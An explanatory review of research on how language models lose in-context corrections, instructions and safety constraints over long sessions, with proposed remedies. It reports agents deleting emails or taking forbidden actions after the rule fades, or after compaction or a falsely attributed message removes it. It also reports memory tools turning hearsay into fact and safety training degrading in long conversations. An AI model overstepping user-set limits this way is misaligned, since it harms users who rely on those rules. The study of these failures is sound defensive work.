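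Reasoning before answering removes part of the problem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented protein classes and experiments and put all the relevant probabilities into the prompt. The models' beliefs were far from correct when they answered without reasoning, but recent open models came close to the exact answer when they reasoned first. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as an ideal reasoner.

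The models tested by Igoe and colleagues also reasoned at length, but their prompts didn't state how likely each finding was under each hypothesis. The programmer's remark doesn't include these likelihoods either. Reasoning can correct the model's arithmetic and still leave it with a poor estimate of how strong her remark is as evidence.

Li and colleagues offer an explanation relevant to reversion. They gave nine open models either a record of 64 coin flips or a summary of the number of heads and tails, which are the same evidence under Bayes' rule. They then added 16 new flips and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many new flips its old belief counted for. The correct number is 64. The old beliefs counted for 20 to 53 flips when based on records and 9 to 151 when based on summaries. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters did no better than those with eight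 billion. When three of the models first wrote out the number of heads and tails as part of their reasoning, the range was 58 to 67 for both forms.

The researchers propose that models keep no running count of evidence and instead estimate its weight from the text each time they answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a record kept only 29% of its weight when the researchers hid its first 48 flips from all the text after the record. A reasoner that stored its log odds as a number should keep them through filler, but a model that recalculates them at turn eighty can get a different result from the same remark because it reads the remark less well.

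This makes the discount assumption more believable, but Li and colleagues didn't test it over any substantial distance in the context. Their only filler was 26 tokens about a town library, which they used as a control for experiments that wrote a belief into the model's internal state. The filler didn't remove that belief in the two smallest models.

### Measuring the discount

The programmer could estimate *f* for her own corrections with a model that reports token probabilities. She would ask for the import routine in four versions of the conversation, with and without the correction and with and without filler, and record the log odds of `open_frame` against `load_frame` each time. Then

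f = (effect of the correction with filler) / (effect of the correction without filler)

where the effect is the difference that the correction makes to the log odds. The invented figures below, in base-10 logarithms, show why she needs all four versions.

| | The correction loses weight | The trained answer gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, no filler | −3 | −3 |
| Correction, no filler | 1 | 1 |
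| No correction, filler | −3 | −5 |
| Correction, filler | −1 | −1 |

In both columns, the model accepts the correction and later returns to `load_frame` with the same confidence. In the first, *f* is 2/4, or 0.5, so the correction has kept half its weight. In the second, *f* is 4/4, so the correction has kept all its weight and the filler has made the trained answer more likely. If a model doesn't report probabilities, she would have to count answers over repeated runs, and estimating odds of 1,000 to 1 would take many thousands of them.

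She should repeat this for facts with weak and strong priors. If the discount depends only on the amount of text, *f* should be about the same for all the facts at a given length, and the model should return first to those with the strongest priors. If *f* falls faster for facts with strong priors, the correction and the prior aren't separate terms that add. This could happen if a correction also suppresses recall of the trained fact, as contradictions did in Paraselli and colleagues' experiments, because the trained answer would then recover as the correction faded.

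## Whether instructions and safety constraints last

Suppose the programmer also tells the model, early in the session, not to write comments in her scripts. This is a constraint, an instruction that forbids or requires a behaviour for the rest of a session. Models usually comment their code, so the constraint opposes a trained habit, just as her correction opposes the trained name `load_frame`. In both cases, a short message has to keep overriding a tendency that remains in the weights, so whatever causes the model to return to `load_frame` could also cause it to start writing comments again.

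The comparison has limits, because a model follows an instruction rather than believing it. "Don't write comments" is neither true nor false, so neither Bayes' rule nor the AGM postulates apply to it directly. The nearest equivalent of preservation is the principle that a constraint stays in force until someone entitled to change it does so. The programmer can therefore cancel her instruction whenever she likes, although changing her mind wouldn't bring back `load_frame`.

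Failing to apply a corrected fact also looks different from failing to follow an instruction. A model contradicts itself if it says the function is now `open_frame` and then writes `load_frame`. But it can accurately say "You asked me not to write comments" and then write one, which disobeys the instruction without contradicting what it said.

### Rules that oppose a habit

To measure how instructions fade, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two chatbots a persona each and had them talk to each other in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*. Models such as LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from their personas within eight rounds. The version published as *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* also reports that attention to the system prompt decayed, and proposes a way to amplify that attention without retraining the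 model.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests instructions that models break by default. The researchers collected constraints from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and kept only those that models broke in at least 70% of responses when not given the constraint. They then simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models. When the user gave one constraint in the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% from the first turn to the last. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by no more than 12%.

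In some conversations, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level after each replacement, even at turn 41. A model can therefore still follow an instruction it has just read late in a conversation, which we wouldn't expect if dilution by total length were the only cause of the decline. But accuracy fell faster after each replacement than it had after the first turn. Canaverde and colleagues also used a sliding window when a conversation outgrew a model's context, so the constraint may no longer have been in the context in some late failures.

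### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, April 2026) compared rules that forbid something with rules that require something, in 4,416 trials on 12 models. In each trial, the model investigated a failing web application and at turn 2 read a policy file with eight rules. Three rules required its replies to begin with "STATUS:", include an incident number and end with the tag AUDIT-OK. The other five forbade bullet points, markdown headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

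The user then kept telling the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against every rule. There were three versions, or arms:

- Arm A added nothing to the conversation.
- Arm B added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all.
- Arm C added descriptions of 20 monitoring tools, of similar length but without the cloud-computing content.

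In arm A, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time. Gamage recorded results for each rule in only four models. The table gives their percentage compliance in arm A at turn 5 and then at turn 25. Each figure is based on about 30 trials.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
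|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 57, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 37, 100 | 100, 100 |
| End with AUDIT-OK | 100, 100 | 47, 33 | 43, 87 | 100, 100 |
| No bullet points | 73, 20 | 60, 10 | 77, 63 | 100, 100 |
| No code blocks | 100, 53 | 100, 93 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| No headers | 100, 87 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
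| No first person | 100, 97 | 100, 93 | 100, 97 | 100, 100 |
| No "however" | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 97 | 100, 100 |

These figures don't fully support the paper's title. Most of the decline comes from the rule about bullet points and, in Mistral, also from the one about code blocks. The models nearly always followed the other prohibitions, but Qwen left out a required tag more than half the time. The rule about bullet points was also partly a requirement, since its full wording was "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points."

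Gemma is an exception to any general claim of decay. It broke no rules in arm A, and only two of its 185 reports in arm B contained bullet points. Gamage doesn't know why. For the other eight models, the data record only whether a report broke at least one rule. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one in every trial at every depth, while GPT-4.1 did so in 10% of arm A trials at turn 5 and 3% at turn 25.

Strong habits are a plausible reason for the failures, since models often use bullet points in technical reports. But they often use headers too, and they mostly followed the rule against headers. All three arms included the policy, so the results don't show how often each model would use bullet points or headers without it.

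All eight rules concern formatting, which a program can check exactly. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal hostnames", but leaves open whether a rule like the second would decay at the same rate.

### Dilution or copying

Gamage attributes the decline to dilution, meaning that the policy receives less attention as tokens accumulate. Arm C tests this explanation. The monitoring tools did less harm than the cloud tools, although their descriptions were longer on average (620 tokens against 482), so token count alone doesn't explain the decline. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the content of the cloud tools accounted for 62% of the extra failures in arm B, and length for the other 38%. In Llama 3.3 70B, content accounted for all of them.

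This rules out the simplest form of the dilution explanation for those two models. Dilution could still play a part if text about cloud computing competes for attention more strongly in a conversation about a failing web application, as related passages did in Gao and colleagues' measurements. Gamage couldn't check this without access to attention weights.

Arm C is also missing for Mistral, the model with the clearest decline. In that model, adding the cloud tools' 10,000 tokens of descriptions lowered compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 from 73% to 50%. From turn 10 on, the descriptions made no consistent difference, and by turn 25 compliance had fallen to 20% in both arms.

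Copying could explain this better. Each reply that begins with "STATUS:" gives the model an example to copy in the next one, whereas a reply without bullet points contains nothing so distinctive to copy. Once bullet points have appeared in one reply, the model can copy those too. The number of such examples depends on the number of turns, not on the tool descriptions.

Gamage objects that if copying sustained the requirements, models would have met them consistently from turn 5, and Nemotron didn't. I don't find this convincing, because Nemotron's compliance with "STATUS:" rose from 57% at turn 5 to 100% at turn 10, as I'd expect if examples had to build up first. But copying doesn't explain everything. A model that obeys "Use numbered lists only" leaves numbered lists in its replies, and these should have helped that rule last.

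Gamage proposes separating the two explanations by replacing the model's earlier replies with ones that obey every rule, then asking for the report at a late turn. If the bullet points still return, their return doesn't depend on the model copying earlier violations. The programmer could run the same test in a copy of her session by replacing the model's earlier scripts with uncommented ones.

### Present but unused

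A model may break a rule that is still in its context. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested for this by making two copies of a conversation, then giving the model its next task in the first and asking it to restate the rule in the second. They used seven recent models and several kinds of constraint, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. In 88.6% of the cases where a model broke the rule in the first copy, it could still state the rule in the second.

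These failures had little to do with conversation length. The average score was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Much of the shortfall from 100% came from one model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, which averaged 62.4%. But twelve turns is a short conversation, and the score also counted a reply as a failure if it obeyed the rule but did the task badly.

Smaller models may lose track of the rules themselves. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B obeyed 89% of the active constraints at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. When prompted to list the current constraints before answering, it obeyed them less often, and only 0.3% of its lists were correct. Listing every rule correctly is harder than restating one, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

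In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested constraints with higher stakes than formatting rules. They studied agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a file system. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email, and the agent complies. After many harmless exchanges, the user asks it to resume the clean-up but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent deletes emails without asking.

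The experiment used 103 tasks, each in four versions. The history was either short or long, and the final request either restated the rule or didn't. The long histories had about 6,000 tokens over 56 to 160 turns. The table shows the results, published in October 2026, as the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short, restated | Short, not restated | Long, restated | Long, not restated |
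|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

A long history and a request that didn't restate the rule together raised GPT-5.5's violation rate from 1.0% to 12.4%, but neither raised it alone. This is better evidence than a decline over turns, because the task, the rule and the tools stayed the same. In 11.5% of matched pairs, GPT-5.5 completed the task safely when the request restated the rule and unsafely when it didn't. Shen and colleagues call such a pair a GHOST event (Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns).

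In the earlier example of dilution, a 20-token message with a margin of 6 would still have more than half of a head's attention at 6,000 tokens. Another possibility is that the agent took the approval rule to apply only to the first clean-up, as a person might after a long break. The same reading was possible in the short conversations, where GPT-5.5 rarely broke the rule, but a longer gap could make it more likely. Asking the agent in a separate copy of the conversation whether the rule still applied would help to settle this.

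Safety constraints also differ from formatting rules in that one violation can do permanent damage. Shen and colleagues show how the risk adds up. If the chance of a violation is at least ε at every opportunity, however the agent has behaved so far, then

P(at least one violation in n opportunities) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.124, the chance of at least one violation in ten resumed tasks is 1 − 0.876¹⁰, or about 73%. This is only an illustration, because real risks vary from task to task, but it shows why 88% compliance can be enough for a rule about comments and far too low for a rule about deleting files.

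Their remedy, STAR-Guard, stores each safety rule when the user states it and adds it back when a related task comes up. A separate program then checks each action before the agent carries it out. In the long conversations where the rule was not restated, this cut GPT-5.5's violation rate from 12.4% to zero. For Qwen3.5-4B, restoring the rule alone cut the rate from 31.1% to 4.3%. Methods that had to find the right rule in the raw history did much worse, with violation rates between 16.5% and 35.3%. These models seem able to follow the rule but often fail to apply it to the new request.

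### Deleted by compaction

A constraint can also disappear from the context. When a session grows too long, the software that runs an agent often replaces the older part of the history with a summary, a step called compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens to constraints during compaction. The June 2026 experiments used seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some other work, the user asked for something one of the rules forbade.

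With the full history in the context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When they were never given the rule, they did what it forbids in 47% of runs.

The models broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it, but in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary left it out. These violations are a return to the training prior, because a model without the rule in its context has only its training to rely on.

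Chen also checked that the conversation's length wasn't responsible. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs after reading a summary that left it out, and in none after Chen put it back. But GLM-5.2, a later version, broke rules at about the same length in Shen and colleagues' experiment. There, the user had attached the rule to a particular task and later resumed that task, which may make a rule easier to overlook than a standing company policy.

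The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them in 93% of runs with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

The programmer's instruction about comments could be lost during compaction, when the software shortens the conversation history. When Chen put the rule in the system prompt, which the software left intact, compaction caused no extra violations. When the rule came in a user's message, violations rose by 50 percentage points. Keeping only recent messages was the worst of the four compaction methods Chen tried, while a method that always kept the oldest turn caused no violations.

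Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, keeps a word-for-word copy of each rule outside the text to be summarised and puts it back after every compaction. The rules took about 47 tokens, and pinning them eliminated violations in all seven models. Pinning didn't make the models overcautious. Three of them completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

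Pinning works only for rules that can be quoted, so it can't protect expectations the user never stated. It also doesn't settle who may cancel a rule. Violations rose to 17% when a recent message, falsely attributed to the operator, withdrew the pinned rule. A model can also fail to apply a pinned rule, especially if much more text follows before the next compaction.

The programmer can tell the two kinds of failure apart by reading the summary, if her software shows it to her. If the summary doesn't mention comments, the model had no instruction left to follow. If the instruction is there, she can ask about it in a copy of the session, as she would for a correction.

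### Losing a persona and returning to one

Models also learn a manner in training, and many will say in a new conversation that they don't have preferences. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined in *CONTEXTECHO* whether this manner lasts through real coding work. They collected 57 sessions from volunteers, the longest with 2,484 user turns. At various points they copied the context and asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. They also asked it after meaningless filler of the same length, so that length alone couldn't explain any difference.

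One model said it had no preference after filler but chose Python after the coding session. A judge model scored such answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the trained manner. After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after filler. In a later extension, the gap was 1.2 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6. This persona drift is a move away from the training prior, whereas a return to `load_frame` is a move towards it.

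Ding and colleagues found the drift at their first measurement, a tenth of the way through a session, and it declined slightly after that. Compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 points across 169 compactions. Text from unrelated sessions produced similar drift, so the drift seems to depend on the context containing real work rather than on what happened in that particular session.

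The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points, but there was no clear effect when they were combined with a GPT judge's scores. Measures that don't need a judge, such as counts of phrases like "as an AI", support some shift. Most of the 23 models were also reading a session that another model had produced, which isn't quite the same as drifting in their own.

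A persona from the system prompt can fail in the opposite direction. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and began to refer to Paul as somebody else after a series of automatic check-ins. The software included the persona in the system prompt only when a session started and left it out of every later turn, although the conversation stayed in the context. This omission caused the change, although the obvious explanation was that the repetitive messages had worn the persona away.

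Fraile Navarro reproduced both situations. None of the 20 sessions failed when the software supplied the persona every time, but 37 of 40 failed when it supplied the persona only at the start. In one type of failure, the model treated Paul as a third party. The number of turns made no difference, as all ten sessions with one check-in and all ten with fifteen failed. Supplying the persona again restored the behavior.

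Without the persona in its system prompt, the agent typically identified itself as Claude, its trained identity, and could do so even after it seemed to have recovered. After the user objected and the conversation returned to normal, only 1 of 18 agents still answered as Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona. An ordinary conversation before the first turn without the persona could keep the agent from visibly treating Paul as someone else, so the conversation history does have some effect. The study covers one model and one piece of software.

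In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate for 20 turns. A model debating a copy of itself settled into its own characteristic style, whatever the topic, but a different model could draw it away from that style. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced, while Claude Haiku changed little and strongly influenced its partners.

### When trained safety behaviour weakens

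A longer context can also weaken behaviour that comes from training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged this problem in ChatGPT, stating that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In the company's example, the model correctly refers someone at risk to a crisis line at first, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

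The training prior explains only what happens when the context contains nothing relevant, and a long, emotional conversation contains much that is relevant. That content may lead the model into a different role or line of thought, as arguments and reading material did in Geng and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI didn't say how much of the problem came from length and how much from what people had written, and it published no measurements with the statement.

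Further training can reduce the problem. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a further improvement in safe responses of 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 16% in those about harm to others. Those tests involved risks that emerged gradually, so they measured both how well a model uses the earlier conversation and whether its safeguards keep working.

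### Constraints with and against training

When a constraint opposes training, the model follows it only because of text in the context, and returns to its trained habit if it overlooks that text or the software deletes it. Losing the text matters less when training also favors the constraint. In Chen's experiments, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

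That second support is useful when an agent is doing routine work and a summary drops the rule. It is less reliable when the conversation pulls the model away from its trained behaviour, as in OpenAI's example. In that case, writing the rule into the system prompt might help, even though it looks redundant at the start. None of these studies tested that combination.

A constraint that agrees with training can also give the programmer false confidence that her instructions still have an effect. Suppose she tells the model never to delete the production database and never to overwrite the sales file. Eighty turns later, in a safe copy of the system, she asks it to delete the database, and it refuses. It might have refused without her instruction, so the test doesn't show that either rule still has an effect. Asking it to overwrite the sales file is a better test, as long as the model will overwrite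 the file in a new session without the rules.

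## Choosing a way to make a correction last

If the model keeps going back to `load_frame`, the programmer can repeat the correction throughout the context, store it outside the context in a memory or a checking program, change how the model weighs the text in its context, or train the new name into the weights. Studies of these methods tested related problems, such as whether a model keeps a persona, a count or an invented fact. None measured how often a model returns to a trained fact after a long stretch of filler, so their results can guide her choice but not settle it.

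### Repeating it in the context

A reminder puts a new copy of the correction close to the point where the model has to use it. The extra tokens alone wouldn't help much. In the earlier example of dilution, a second 20-token copy would raise the correction's attention share at 100,000 tokens only from 0.07 to 0.14. If a reminder helps much more than that increase would suggest, it's probably because the reminder is recent.

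Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested reminders on a very easy task. Qwen3-8B received one record per message and had to number its replies consecutively. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, the count went wrong within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs. When Serval also added a line stating the last correct count, no runs went wrong. With neutral text of the same length instead of that line, 19 of 20 runs failed.

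A single reminder did much less. In each of the 15 runs with an error, Serval gave one reminder after the first error. Five runs never recovered, one recovered only briefly, four recovered and later went wrong again, four stayed correct to the end, and one finished too soon to tell. In a separate experiment without the irrelevant text, Serval added ten to the model's count at one step, and all 20 runs continued from the wrong number. With a reminder before every later message, all 20 returned to the correct count within two steps.

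The wrong count was a stale value, not something the model had learned in training. But if the model has already written `load_frame` in a script, the programmer should repeat the new name and also fix or delete that script.

The reminder's content also matters. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona slowed the later decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the whole persona description slowed it by 35% to 38%. An instruction about the particular behaviour that had drifted slowed it by 87%.

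That last figure may overstate the benefit. A monitoring model wrote the instructions after seeing the same 18 ratings that made up the final score, so it could tailor the instructions to the test. Still, the result suggests that telling the model "your last script calls a function that no longer exists; use `open_frame`" would work better than telling it "remember what I said about the library".

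Leins and colleagues found no overall advantage in waiting for the persona to slip before intervening. The model could see each reminder for only one reply, and the effect seems to have been short-lived. When the reminder was the full persona description, sent on a fixed schedule, ratings rose by an average of 0.8 points over stretches with a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 over stretches without one, though the 5.2 includes an early fall before the first reminder.

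Reminders can take few tokens. Serval's added about 16 to a prompt of nearly 6,700. Longer reminders can do harm. When Serval repeated the full rules of the task before every step, every run soon made mistakes in recognising duplicate records, and runs without the repetition didn't make those mistakes that early. The test was small, with eight runs on the main machine, but it's a reason to repeat one sentence rather than a page of project rules.

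### Keeping it outside the context

A memory is a store of notes that software loads into the context when they seem relevant. It can carry a correction through compaction and into new sessions. Constraint pinning, which restores a rule's exact words after each compaction, is a simple form of memory. Many commercial memory products instead have a language model rewrite what users say into short facts, which can change the meaning.

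Kwon (2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, in *Manufactured Confidence*. When someone mentioned in passing that Alice had been promoted, the products stored a flat statement that she was an administrator. Both did this every time in the main test, while a control that stored the original sentences never did. An agent then relied on the stored statement to handle access requests. With the flat statement in memory, the agent wrongly granted 81% of requests on all five models. When the stored statement was that she was "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to between 0% and 40%.

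Both products worked well when the conversation included the news that Alice had lost the role, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the news came up only in another session, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The programmer's note about `open_frame` could become outdated in the same way if a later release restored the old name and nobody updated the note.

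Labeling the planted memory "unverified" wasn't a good remedy, because the agent still wrongly granted between 28% and 52% of requests. Telling the agent to distrust its memory made it refer every request to a person, even when the memory was right. Letting it consult a reliable staff directory eliminated both problems in the three models Kwon tested this way.

A note should also keep the reason for a conclusion. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an order for seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2. Someone wrongly adds up the pens to $27 instead of $18, so the order total comes to $55 instead of $46. If the memory keeps only the order total, the model can't recalculate it when someone later points out that the pens were added up wrongly. On τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, such a correction led to the right action at most 14% of the time when the memory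 had dropped the source information, compared with 60% to 100% when it had kept it.

The programmer can usually supply the right name herself, so she depends less on recalculation. But a note containing only "use `open_frame`" doesn't show that the instruction was based on the release notes, which matters if she later says those release notes were for a different package.

Frequent rewriting can make a model's saved notes less useful. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles it could solve without help. The model kept a file of lessons and revised it after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every puzzle. These were general lessons rather than single facts, but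 the programmer has little reason to let software keep rephrasing a sentence that is already short and correct.

A program outside the model can instead check what the model does. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to agents that control a robot arm, for example to put a carton of juice in a basket without touching a wine bottle. The agents often hit the obstacle even though the prompt forbade it and they had mentioned it in their reasoning.

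In the new system, the agent proposes a route as a series of points. A program compares these points with the obstacle's measured position. If the gripper, or anything it holds, would come too close, the program rejects the route and the agent has to plan again. A separate procedure chooses a safe direction from which to grasp or release an object. With GPT-6 Astra, the obstacle stayed in place in 91.9% of runs, up from 34.4%, and the agent completed the task in 81.2%, up from 50.0%.

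The obstacle's position is kept outside the conversation, so the check works equally well after ten tokens or a hundred thousand. The researchers argue that this protects the rule from a growing context, but they didn't vary the context's length, and much of the original failure may have been poor planning. Habit also seems to have played a part. When the obstacle stood beside the target, GPT-6 Astra avoided collisions 50.6% of the time, but only 19.4% of the time when given a set of stored skills. Those skills came from scenes without obstacles, much as `load_frame` comes from a time when that name worked.

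The programmer could add a few lines of code that reject any script that calls `load_frame`. This check would take almost no computing time, but it would catch only the patterns it was written to find. It could miss a script that assembles the name from pieces, and it wouldn't stop the model from telling a colleague that the old name still works. In the robot study, too, the obstacle moved in about 8% of runs despite the checks.

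### Changing how the model reads the context

Researchers have also tried to make models rely more on whatever the context contains. An early method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the relevant text and exaggerates the difference. For each possible next token,

adjusted score = (1 + α) · (score with the text) − α · (score without it)

where α sets the strength. The same formula applies to the log odds of one token against another. In the earlier Bayesian example, filler reduced the log odds of `open_frame` from 1 to −1, and without the correction they were −3. With α = 1, the adjusted log odds are 2 × (−1) − (−3) = 1, so the method exactly restores what the filler took away. But if the correction had lost all its influence, both scores would be the same and there would be no difference to exaggerate.

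Results with real models were uneven. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, scored how often a model chose an answer from the context over its trained one, giving harder cases more weight. On one set of questions, context-aware decoding raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 42.6 to 67.7 but lowered Llama-3-70B's from 38.1 to 37.0. For their own method, they trained two small models, one to follow the context and one to follow what it had already learned, and added a multiple of the difference between their next-token scores to the large model's. This raised Qwen's score to 89.3 and Llama's to 66.7.

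Activation steering works on the model's internal vectors. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, recorded the vector at the last token of many questions, with and without a contradictory passage. They calculated the average difference,

v = (average vector without the passage) − (average vector with it)

and added a multiple of *v* at one layer while the model answered. A positive multiple favours the trained answer, and a negative one favours the context. The same vector worked on questions from other datasets.

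Steering towards the context helped a lot when a retrieved document was written to contradict the model's training, raising Llama-3.1-8B's score from 62% to 82%. The gains were usually smaller in long conversations, where ten of the twelve measured across four models and three benchmarks were under five points. One possible reason is that steering makes a model give more weight to a remark but doesn't help it find the remark. When no contradictory passage was present, steering reduced accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7% on questions the models had always answered correctly.

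A programmer with an ordinary subscription to a commercial model can make little use of either kind of method, because context-aware decoding needs the scores for possible next tokens and steering needs access to the internal vectors. Even with an open model, both increase the influence of the context in general, so they would strengthen an old script or a false claim along with her correction. Redirecting attention to the current value is more selective, but a program has to identify that value first.

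### Writing it into the weights

A fact in the weights takes up no room in the context, so filler text can't dilute it the way it dilutes a statement made there, but further training can damage it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts below −10°C. They then asked the model about the first nineteen, including questions that required it to use a fact, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

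If the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. If it used 24 varied examples of each fact, the model answered 46% correctly. In a further experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten others. Its accuracy on the first fact was then 44% to 48% if the later facts had varied examples and 8% to 9% if they didn't, regardless of how it had learned the first. A company that used varied examples to train in the new function name could therefore lose it by training in the next ten corrections without them.

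Later training can also erode facts edited into a model's weights. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), fine-tuning on unrelated data usually weakened these edits. In the worst case, the success rate on a thousand edited facts fell from 93% to 50%.

The trained answer also tends to remain in the model after its weights are edited. ROME and MEMIT change a fact by adjusting feed-forward weights directly, for instance so that the model says Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) searched for a small set of these weights that would undo many different edits when set to zero. In three models, zeroing typically under 10% of the weights in an edited layer made the original answer more likely again for 68% to 82% of edits not used in the search.

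The edits seem to work by making later attention layers respond strongly to a new signal, which outweighs the original fact. Holmov and colleagues think this explains why such edits often fail to spread to related facts. An edited model could therefore still produce the old answer, as could a model that is only following a correction in its context.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also leave traces of the old fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that a model could give the new answer when asked a question but accept both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. A coding model in this state might write `open_frame` but still approve a colleague's script that calls `load_frame`. In the earlier tests, synthetic document fine-tuning made models accept new facts more deeply, but it required tens of thousands of documents for each fact.

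### How the methods compare

The table rates each method against the five requirements for a lasting correction. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far. No study tested the third requirement directly by giving the model a surprise like the semicolons in the sales file.

| | Reminder | Memory | External check | Decoding or steering | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Good if the model accepts the fact at all | Depends on the note's wording | Controls actions, not beliefs | Improved, but unevenly | Good soon after training |
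| Survival of filler | Good just before use | Good if the software retrieves the note | Good | Small gains in most tests | Probably good within a session |
| Survival of unrelated surprises | Probably good if repeated afterwards | At risk if software rewrites notes | Good | Unknown | Poor if the news needs more training |
| Spread to consequences | Partial | Partial | Only to what it checks | Unknown | Better with varied examples than direct edits |
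| Openness to counter-evidence | Good if she changes the reminder | Good if the note keeps its source | Only if someone updates it | Follows later text, true or false | Poor without more training |
| Main cost | A few tokens each time | Software and upkeep | A program for each rule | Access to the model | Data and training |
| Typical failure | One reminder loses to the model's own history | Hearsay becomes fact | An action it doesn't cover | False text gains influence too | Later training erodes it |

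A programmer can combine methods that have different weaknesses. A check catches bad scripts but doesn't affect the model's answers, while a reminder affects both scripts and answers, but less reliably. Combining a reminder with steering is less promising because both depend on the model reading the correction in its context.

### When the correction is false

Anything that makes the model hold firmly to a true correction will also help it hold to a false one. In Serval's experiment, the model continued from a wrong count as faithfully as it had from the right one. Kwon's agents acted on a confidently worded note whether or not it was true. Slocum and colleagues found that fine-tuning made models defend false facts when challenged.

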